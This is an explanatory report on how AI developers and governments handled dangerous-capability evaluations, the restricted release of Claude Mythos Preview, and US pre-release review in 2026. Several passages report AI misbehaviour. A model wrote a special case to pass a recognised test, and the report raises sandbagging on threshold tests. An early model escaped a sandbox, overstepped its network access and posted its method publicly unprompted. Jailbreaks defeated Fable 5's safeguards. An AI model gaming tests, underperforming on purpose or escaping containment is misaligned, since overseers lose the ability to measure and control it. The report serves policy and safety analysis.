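A negative result is fairly reassuring, but after a positive one the odds that the model has the capability are roughly even. The test gets worse as models that lack the capability improve. If it flagged 90 per cent of those models, a positive result would leave the probability at 30 per cent, where it started. This is roughly what happened with the virology questions that every recent model could pass.

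### What makes a test mislead

Weak elicitation mainly undermines negative results. In its 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low. In the example, if poor elicitation reduced the share of dangerous models caught from 90 to 60 per cent, and nothing else changed, a model that tested negative would have a 22 per cent chance of being dangerous instead of 7 per cent.

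Even careful testing can underestimate what a model can do. While SecureBio was testing ChatGPT agent, the product apparently changed. It began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning instead of carrying out long searches, and on some questions it then did worse than o3. Testers usually remove a model's safeguards to see its full ability, but Anthropic found that on one virology task its finished models did better than the versions without safeguards. OpenAI says its results are a lower bound on what the model can do, and any such score should be read that way.

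Written tests are also poor substitutes for laboratory work. Someone who can write a good plan may still be unable to grow a virus, and Anthropic calls text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for the real world. Most experts Anthropic surveyed thought hands-on knowledge was important, but some thought that people overstate it as a barrier. A written score can also be too high because a model with internet access may look up the answers instead of working them out. That makes the score a poor measure of reasoning, but it matters less for a threshold about helping novices, since an attacker can use the answer either way.

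The obvious remedy is to test people in a real laboratory on harmless tasks. Anthropic supported an extensive trial of this kind, but Anthropic (2026) reported that the results were still ambiguous. The trial also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Laboratory trials can therefore show a good deal about how AI helps novices in general, but they will seldom finish in time to inform a decision about a particular release.

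A model that recognises a test could deliberately distort the result. Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes a programming exercise in which the model identified the test and wrote a special case to pass it. The special case was meant to raise the score, but on a threshold test a model would avoid restrictions by lowering it. The programming case is not evidence that any model distorted a biology result, but it shows that models can tell some tests apart from ordinary work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. If so, negative results will be less reliable, and developers will need other evidence, such as studies of what happens inside the model.

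### What earlier notice would have added

OpenAI warned outsiders in June, 29 days before it released ChatGPT agent. The warning named no model and contained no test results, so a DNA supplier would have learned that the danger was growing but not which part of its screening to improve. OpenAI also invited government researchers and non-profit groups to a biodefence meeting in July. Since the agent had safeguards, the more important deadline was the arrival of a similar model without them, and even a vague warning was useful in preparing for that.

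Earlier notice would have helped most with the design of the tests. A reviewer who saw Anthropic's trial design in advance could have pointed out that no model could reach the upper limit. An institute in contact with both companies could have asked them to use the same tasks and larger groups. Four times as many participants would roughly halve the margin of error, and OpenAI's quizzes show that groups of about 40 are feasible. The institute would also have known that two leading developers were approaching the same threshold within about two months of each other, which is more informative than either case alone.

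Outsiders contributed a good deal where the companies gave them access. UK AISI and CAISI had early access to ChatGPT agent's safeguards. Over four rounds of testing, UK AISI found seven universal attacks, which get past the safeguards on a wide range of questions, and OpenAI fixed them all. UK AISI had an advantage over real attackers because OpenAI had shown it the policy text and the monitoring systems' reasoning. But this was a test of the safeguards, using questions that OpenAI supplied, and not an independent judgment about the threshold.

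Anthropic handles nuclear risks differently. It leaves all the testing to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which gives the company only general results and guidance because the details are secret. The same approach could work for the most sensitive parts of biology, but the company would then depend on a judgment it cannot check.

Some of the biological results would also have helped defenders directly. Anthropic tested whether its models could design DNA that would both work and get past suppliers' screening. Each model managed one or the other, but not both. Suppliers could use the details to find weak points in their screening before a better model does. The Frontier Model Forum's middle tier, which includes some suppliers, would be a suitable channel for sharing them.

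### The cost of a false alarm

If Claude Opus 4 was actually below the threshold, Anthropic's precaution had drawbacks but no immediate benefit. Its classifiers are separate AI models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate work. Anthropic described the extra computing as moderate, exempted some vetted users from the blocking, and kept the option of returning to weaker safeguards if further tests showed that the model did not need ASL-3. In 2026 it called the overall cost to the company reasonable.

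Safeguards against biological misuse also hinder biologists. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, OpenAI's main monitor caught 84 per cent of the dangerous content, but 35 per cent of what it flagged was harmless. The rate will be different in everyday use, because most questions are easier to classify. The burden can still be heavy. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a general-use model, with almost all biology questions blocked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi complained that even some questions comically remote from biology made the system switch to an older model. A student can put up with this, but it is a real loss to someone working on a vaccine.

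Whether precaution is worth its cost depends on the probability of danger and the size of the harm. If the safeguards would prevent the harm entirely, they are worth having when

probability of the capability × expected harm without safeguards > cost of the safeguards.

To justify the safeguards, the expected harm from an unprotected dangerous model needs to be only about twice their cost at 49 per cent, and about 15 times their cost at 7 per cent. The expected harm from an engineered pandemic could easily exceed 15 times the cost, even after allowing for the small chance that anyone would try to cause one and succeed. So when safeguards are cheap, a developer should probably keep them even after a negative result from a test like the one in the example. Delaying a release for a year, or blocking most of biology, requires much stronger evidence.

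*Risky Business*, from the security non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), praises OpenAI's decision to act without definitive evidence as an example for other developers. That praise is fair for a company choosing its own safeguards, but the approach is less effective at persuading anyone else. A government or competitor that hears "we cannot rule it out" about every new model has little reason to act on the next announcement. Anthropic conceded this in 2026, when it wrote that its uncertainty made a weak case for industry-wide action.

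### The thresholds since 2025

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the original version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for the original biological threshold. It recommends stricter measures for more dangerous capabilities, but says it cannot commit to adopting them alone.

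One reason Anthropic gave was that its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, although passing them did not show that the risk was high. It also said that governments had been slow to act, and that some of the strictest protections, such as security against the most capable states, might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic also argued in the policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This is a serious argument, but a promise that depends on competitors' behaviour protects the public least when competition is most intense. OpenAI had made a similar allowance in April 2025, when it said it might release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a comparable one.

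In place of the old commitments, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model. These documents should help outsiders check its reasoning but give them little warning before a release. The company also promises to report within 30 days on certain models that only its own staff use, but this promise covers only the risks of misaligned AI and automated research, so a new biological capability in an unreleased model does not trigger a report.

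The July 2026 version of the policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which Anthropic calls CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 closely follows the 2025 wording and concerns help for people with basic technical training. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could cause a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists whose expertise such a project would otherwise need.

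Anthropic no longer treats the lower threshold as an open question. It judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. The uncertainty is now about the higher threshold, CB-2. Anthropic decided that the earlier Mythos 5 had not reached it, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence independently, points out that this conclusion depends heavily on labor-intensive evaluations. These are hard to repeat for every new model, so the problem of 2025 is likely to recur at the higher threshold, where the safeguards are more demanding.

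OpenAI has kept its High threshold and applied it to later models, including gpt-5-thinking and, in August 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. In 2026 it also used the same reasoning for cybersecurity, announcing that it could not rule out that a model had reached "Critical", the level above High. It published this the day after reaching the conclusion, which shows that a developer can disclose a possible danger before resolving its uncertainty. In 2025, by contrast, it had announced ChatGPT agent's classification on the day of release.

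## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write working attacks on them with little human help. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access so that they could repair important software before attackers had anything similar. This programme, Project Glasswing, resembles the cyber case O'Brien and colleagues imagined in 2024, except that Anthropic, rather than a government office, ran it.

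Anthropic restricted the model voluntarily. Its *System Card* (2026) explains in a footnote that the company's safety policy did not require the restriction. A competitor with a similar policy could have put such a model on general sale.

### From first use to announcement

Signs of unusual ability appeared early in training. Anthropic worried that the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time it spent 24 hours reviewing an early version's behaviour before letting staff use it widely, which they began to do on 24 February. In the same month, several weeks before the announcement, Anthropic started its own defensive work, using an early version to search open-source code for flaws.

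Internal use carried risks that outsiders could not prepare for. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape a sandbox (an isolated computer) and send the researcher a message. The model did both after gaining broad internet access from a system meant to reach only a few services. It then posted details of its method, without being asked, on several obscure public websites. Anthropic disclosed the episode in April.

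The public got its first hint of the model from a leak in late March. Fortune reported that Anthropic was testing it and thought it posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity companies fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026). Investors could act on this news immediately, but it came without any fixes that a hospital could install.

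By the week of the announcement, Anthropic had briefed senior US officials, including some at the cybersecurity agency CISA and the testing centre CAISI. A company official told reporters that involving the government early had been a priority "from the start". Defense One's *Spy agencies eye new Anthropic AI model that spots cyber flaws* gives no dates for the briefings, so they could have taken place weeks before the announcement or the day before.

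Others in government heard later. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) places a briefing for congressional staff in late April. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* reports that the chief information officers of federal agencies were briefed on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement, and members of the House Homeland Security Committee in mid-May. California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, issued a public bulletin, *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), on 28 April. The bulletin gave the release date as 14 April, a week after the actual date.

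Outside the United States, Britain was in the best position to get an early warning and act on it. UK AISI tested the model before deployment and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British businesses, so a worrying result could quickly lead to practical advice. The EU's duty to notify was already in force, but no public list of notices shows when the European Commission heard about Mythos. Governments without a testing institute or a notification law had to rely mainly on what Anthropic published.

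### How much lead time each group had

The programme's lead time depends on when rivals caught up. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other developers to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, which means 2 December 2026 at the earliest. UK AISI measured a gap of nearly seven months between open-weight and closed models on its simulated network attack, which gives a slightly earlier date of about 7 November.

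| Group | What it received | Days until 7 November | Days until 2 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's staff | The model, 24 February | 256 | 281 |
| First partners | The model, by 7 April | 214 | 239 |
| General public | The announcement, 7 April | 214 | 239 |
| Readers of California's bulletin | A warning, 28 April | 193 | 218 |
| Federal information officers | Briefings, from 7 May | 184 | 209 |
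| Second group of partners | The model, 2 June at the earliest | 158 | 183 |
| CISA | The model, early June | About 150 | About 175 |

The earlier example assumed that defenders need 180 days to check a finding and prepare. By that standard, the first partners had enough time with the model on either date. The second group, which included power, water and healthcare organisations, had enough time only on the later date, with three days to spare. CISA did not have enough time on either date. If rivals took the full 12 months, every group would have had nearly a year.

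Some of the differences are smaller than they appear in the table, because everyone could read the announcement on 7 April. From that day, a water company could install updates faster. But it could not use the model to search its own control software for flaws until Anthropic gave it access, and it could not install fixes that its suppliers had not yet written.

### CISA's briefing without access

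Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that CISA did not have access to the model, although the National Security Agency was using it, CAISI was reportedly testing it, and the Treasury was negotiating for access. It is unclear why CISA lacked access. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff, and the president had proposed cutting its budget by up to $707 million, so it may have been too weak to push for access.

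Members of a private online group devoted to unreleased models apparently gained access to Mythos without permission, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in CSO Online's *CISA last in line for access to Anthropic Mythos* (2026). Bloomberg relied on one unnamed member of the group.

CISA received full access in early June, about two months after the first partners, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026). The White House had still not told the agency how to use the model.

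With only a briefing, CISA could warn people that attacks might become easier, but it could not find out which products were most exposed or check Anthropic's description for itself. This mattered outside the agency because power companies and banks often look to CISA to decide which repairs are most urgent. Microsoft and Apple could search their own code without CISA's help, so the delay probably harmed CISA's advice more than the search for flaws.

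### What UK AISI tested

One of the two kinds of test UK AISI used was capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

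These tasks test skills separately, whereas an attacker has to combine them. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and the results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better.

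The simulation was easier than many real attacks in other ways. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders or defensive software, and it was not penalised for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself, but could not say whether it would succeed against good defences. In a separate external test described in Anthropic's system card, the model found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox.

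The first version also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulation of an attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer network, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment itself. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10.

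The rise from three successes to six could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer version would get at least six of those successes about 18 per cent of the time. The success on Cooling Tower is more convincing evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had not completed it.

Even a modest rise in the success rate matters to an attacker who can try again. If attempts are independent, an attacker who makes two has a 51 per cent chance of at least one success at the first version's rate and an 84 per cent chance at the second's. The simulated network had no defenders, whereas real defenders would often notice the first failed attempt.

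A power company that relied on the first test might reasonably have put off work on its industrial systems. The later version removed the basis for that decision, though the model's name had not changed. Requiring developers to disclose only one set of results before release would leave the same gap. Developers should state which version produced each result and report again when further training or better tools clearly improve the model's performance.

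UK AISI also estimates how quickly cyber ability is growing. It measures the length of task, in an expert's working time, that a model can complete with an 80 per cent success rate. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model would change that only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

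The institute could not tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. Its tests were also becoming too easy. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and the longest would take an expert only 12 hours. The figure of 4.7 months is therefore probably too long for recent models, but the tests cannot show by how much.

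A warning is less useful when the length of task that models can complete doubles faster, because defenders prepare against a model that others soon surpass. Over 180 days, that length grows by a factor of about 1.7 if it doubles every eight months, and about 2.4 if it doubles every 4.7 months.

### What defenders did with the time

*Project Glasswing* (2026), an update Anthropic published on 22 May, reports that the first partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in about a month. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed in total.

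More information is available about open-source software, which Anthropic searched itself. Security firms checked many of the findings before Anthropic reported them to each project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the company's totals for reports and repairs in May, and Anthropic (2026) published new totals in November.

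| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Repaired | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a repair doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number awaiting repair nearly tripled. Maintainers repaired 532 flaws in 164 days, or about three a day. At that rate, repairing the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even with no new reports. Some of these may be false alarms, because 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check. If a third of the backlog needed no repair, the rest would still take two and a half years.

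VulnCheck, a security company, counted far fewer repairs. It found that only 217 flaws had been fixed and another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that VulnCheck counted entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's 629 includes every repair it knows that maintainers have released, whether or not they answered the report. Neither figure covers repairs that partners such as Microsoft made to their own products. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ended its analysis with an advertisement.

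The choice of count changes the trend as well as the total. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity reported just 15 new fixes since September. But Anthropic's own total, which *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) put at 421 in September, rose by 208 over the same two months. Dividing the fixes by all 37,966 possible flaws is also misleading, since maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them.

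VulnCheck's complaint about the burden on maintainers is much stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent as serious. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They rejected 19 as not being security flaws, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

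Checking was a bottleneck for Anthropic too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) announced a scanning service that maintainers can request. At that point, the company had reviewed only about 6,000 of 29,000 possible flaws. The service gets findings to maintainers sooner but leaves them more of the checking.

AI can help write repairs, but it is not yet reliable enough to clear the backlog unsupervised. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex flaws. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or changed how the program behaved. Companies with their own engineers can catch such mistakes. In three weeks, customers of an Anthropic security product used an older Claude model to repair over 2,100 flaws,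 mostly in their own code. A volunteer with a long queue of reports has less time to check each repair.

More lead time would therefore have helped large companies more than small projects, which were mainly short of people. Anthropic has promised $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations and up to $100 million in credits for using its models. The donations can pay for people to check and repair code, but the credits are likely to produce still more findings.

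Delay in reporting has its own drawbacks. Garrity found 18 cases in which maintainers had repaired a flaw before Anthropic told them about it. The number of ledger entries marked as duplicates also rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that other people increasingly find the same flaws. From January 2027, Anthropic will normally publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and other flaws after 45. It will allow more time for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure.

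The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers are likely to find a flaw within weeks anyway. But it means Anthropic may publish flaws that overworked maintainers have not repaired. Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to repair on average, well within the new deadline, but that average leaves out flaws that nobody had repaired yet.

### The charge of hype

Some critics thought the alarm was excessive. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called the reaction "drama". Smaller models could also find one of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, which suggested that the capability was already more widely available than the announcement implied.

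Anthropic partly agrees with that criticism, and acknowledged in May that many generally available models could find large numbers of flaws. The smaller models' success proves less if they were directed to the relevant code, because recognising a flaw in a short passage is much easier than finding it among millions of lines. Finding a flaw is also easier than turning it into an attack. Claude Opus 4.6 found many flaws in Firefox but exploited them only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had discovered, the newer model reliably picked out the most useful flaws and wrote working attacks, although the test left out some of the browser's normal defences.

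Anthropic designed and ran that comparison, and a company has something to gain from describing its product as dangerous. The description advertises the product's power, attracts governments' attention and makes admission to a restricted programme look like a privilege. Anthropic was also charging for the model. Its *Project Glasswing* lists prices of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. But by restricting the release, the company gave up potential sales to everyone else.

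UK AISI's results are better evidence because the institute does not profit from the model's reputation. They support a real improvement in carrying out long attacks, as the average rose from 16 steps to 22 and the model achieved the first complete takeovers. But Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, could get halfway through. By 22 May, about six weeks after Anthropic's announcement, UK AISI had also reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Nobody had shown that the capability worked against a well-defended network.

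VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic, found that attackers had exploited only two, and took this as a sign that the danger was overstated. This is weak evidence, because attackers did not have Mythos Preview and the programme was meant to repair flaws before anyone could exploit them. A low number would be expected whether the programme had prevented attacks or the flaws had never been dangerous.

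OpenAI set a precedent in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi now regards that model as harmless but the original concern as reasonable. That concern was mostly a general fear of the unknown, whereas Anthropic could point to particular flaws and working attacks. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, also found the restriction on Mythos justified. A temporary restriction requires less certainty than a permanent one because a company can lift it when better evidence arrives.

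### Who should hear first

Anthropic had good reasons to start with the makers of widely used software. When Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw, hundreds of millions of customers benefit, including many who could never have used the model. The Linux Foundation, another launch partner, supports software that runs much of the internet. Giving the model to 50 hospitals instead would have protected far fewer people, because hospitals rarely write the software they depend on.

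The choice also gave some companies an advantage over their competitors. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the launch partners. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, could study the new threat directly, while other security companies had to rely on published information. All the launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, although people everywhere use their products.

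The expansion in June reached organisations in more than 15 countries and added neglected industries. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by this measure is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible when places are limited, but it disadvantages small countries. An electricity grid that serves five million people would fall far short of 100 million, even though its failure could be a national disaster.

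Access cannot go to everyone who might deserve it, because each new partner is another possible source of a leak. If each partner had an independent 1 per cent chance of letting an unauthorised person in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. The report of unauthorised users within weeks of the launch suggests this risk was real. Wider access becomes safer as the model's safeguards improve and as rivals match its capabilities.

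Government selection would be more accountable but not necessarily fairer. The American agencies that got Mythos Preview early included the National Security Agency, which spies as well as defends, but not the main civilian defensive agency. Officials might also favour domestic companies. A government can also close a programme, as the United States showed in June when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the successors to Mythos Preview.

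A better arrangement would treat warnings and access to the model as separate decisions. Warnings are easy to share, so national cybersecurity agencies could all receive them at the same time, including those of countries with no AI industry. A company could publish its criteria for access, reserve places for public cybersecurity agencies such as CISA, and let an outside body review refusals. Commercial rivals would still disagree about the results, but they would know why one bank had the model and another did not.

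Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that by October, Anthropic had combined Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals and created three levels of access. In June, the company had estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Its two groups of partners totalled about 200.

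## United States government review of models before release in 2026

At the start of 2026, the US government tested new AI models only by agreement with their developers. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order that planned voluntary reviews and disclaimed any power to license models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone in response. Officials had known about both models before their release, so the episode shows that early awareness is of limited use when nobody has agreed what to do with the information.

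### Testing by agreement

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The institute would receive their major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) explained in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The Trump administration later renamed the institute CAISI and renegotiated both agreements.

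CAISI added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards or none. CAISI can also test in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part. This partly matches Hersman's idea of combining companies' findings with secret intelligence.

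The agreements give early awareness only to a small group of officials. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 versions did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Meta was still not among the five companies in May 2026. CAISI also cannot delay a release because of what it finds. Pistillo and Stix would count that as an advantage, but someone else in government then has to decide whether a finding is serious enough to act on, and no procedure for that existed at the time.

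CAISI was not in a strong position to create one. Its director, Chris Fall, had just replaced a former Anthropic employee whom the administration reportedly pushed out after four days, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump was due to sign an order on model reviews on 21 May, with technology executives present, but called off the signing hours beforehand. According to Fortune (2026), he told reporters he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He signed a revised version without a ceremony on 2 June. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found them nearly the same, except that the maximum length of the government's review had been cut from 90 days to 30. Some industry officials had wanted a 14-day limit.

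The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has three main parts. Agencies must develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early.

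The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as the period before public release. If the government received a model on 1 September, the partners could have it on 1 October, and the public some time after that. The order sets no minimum time between the partners' access and public release. In the earlier example, defenders needed 30 days to check a finding and 150 to prepare, so the government's review would cover only the checking. Most of the preparation would depend on how long the partners had the model before its public release, and on whether they included the people who had to make repairs.

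The order covers only cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking.

#### Delay and competition with China

UK AISI found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 was between four and nearly seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. One way to judge the downside of a review is by how much of that lead it would use up.

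| Length of review | Share of a four-month lead | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 11% | 7% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% |
| 90 days | 74% | 42% |

A 90-day review would be expensive on these figures, and Trump's worry about it was reasonable. The figures for 30 days are less alarming, and they overstate the cost. The developer can train its next model while sales are delayed, and some of the 30 days will overlap with tests it would have run anyway. Chinese developers also gain nothing directly from the wait. The stronger objection is that 30 days may be too short for a difficult evaluation, since Anthropic's biological trials took much longer.

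#### A secret threshold

Classifying the test makes sense because if the questions were public, developers could train their models on them and foreign governments could see which attacks most worry the NSA. But the threshold is classified too. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria, though it usually can when the government sets a standard.

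Outsiders are worse off than developers, who can at least ask. If the NSA's director decided that a model was not covered, outsiders could not tell whether the model was weak, the threshold was high or officials had made an exception. The government could publish the kinds of task in its test and the score that makes a model covered while keeping the test itself secret, as universities do with exams.

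The NSA is also an awkward choice because it spies as well as defends, and may have its own use for an unknown software flaw. Ropes & Gray expects foreign developers to hesitate before submitting a model to an American intelligence agency.

#### What "voluntary" covers

The companies that most need review are the least likely to take part in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that suspects a problem with its model can stay out or submit the model late. A developer that expects a good result has little to lose by taking part. The Congressional Research Service lists refusal by major developers among the possible gaps in coverage, along with narrow criteria and reviews that are too short.

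It also warns that the scheme would put sensitive details of several companies' best models in federal systems, making those systems a more attractive target for thieves. The order promises protection against hacking and careless or disloyal insiders, but the danger depends heavily on what the government holds. A thief who breaks into an agency gets reports and test results if officials test the model on the developer's computers, but may get the model itself if the agency has a copy of the weights. Remote testing should therefore be the normal method, with copies only for tests that must take place on classified systems.

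Companies feared that the voluntary scheme would become mandatory. Section 3(c) of the order is meant to reassure them by stating that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. The clause limits only what officials can do under that section. It does not restrict powers that Congress has granted in other laws, and the Commerce Department soon used one of those powers.

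### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. The events below follow Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

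| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control letter |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
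| 26 June | The Commerce Department exempts selected users of Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The department commonly uses such letters in the chip trade to restrict sales to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. This one applied to every foreign national. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the letter also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties.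 Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it blocked American users too.

The law firm Mayer Brown examined the letter's two legal grounds in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

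Both are open to challenge. The department had never treated access to an AI model as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no source code or technology. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department lacked it. A regulation about military intelligence in a few countries is also a strange basis for restricting office workers in Canada. A customer with employees there sued to overturn the letter.

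Mayer Brown thinks the risk had some factual basis, since foreign intelligence services would want a model with Mythos's reported abilities. The government had better grounds for worrying about the model than for its choice of law.

#### How serious the bypass was

The letter did not describe the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

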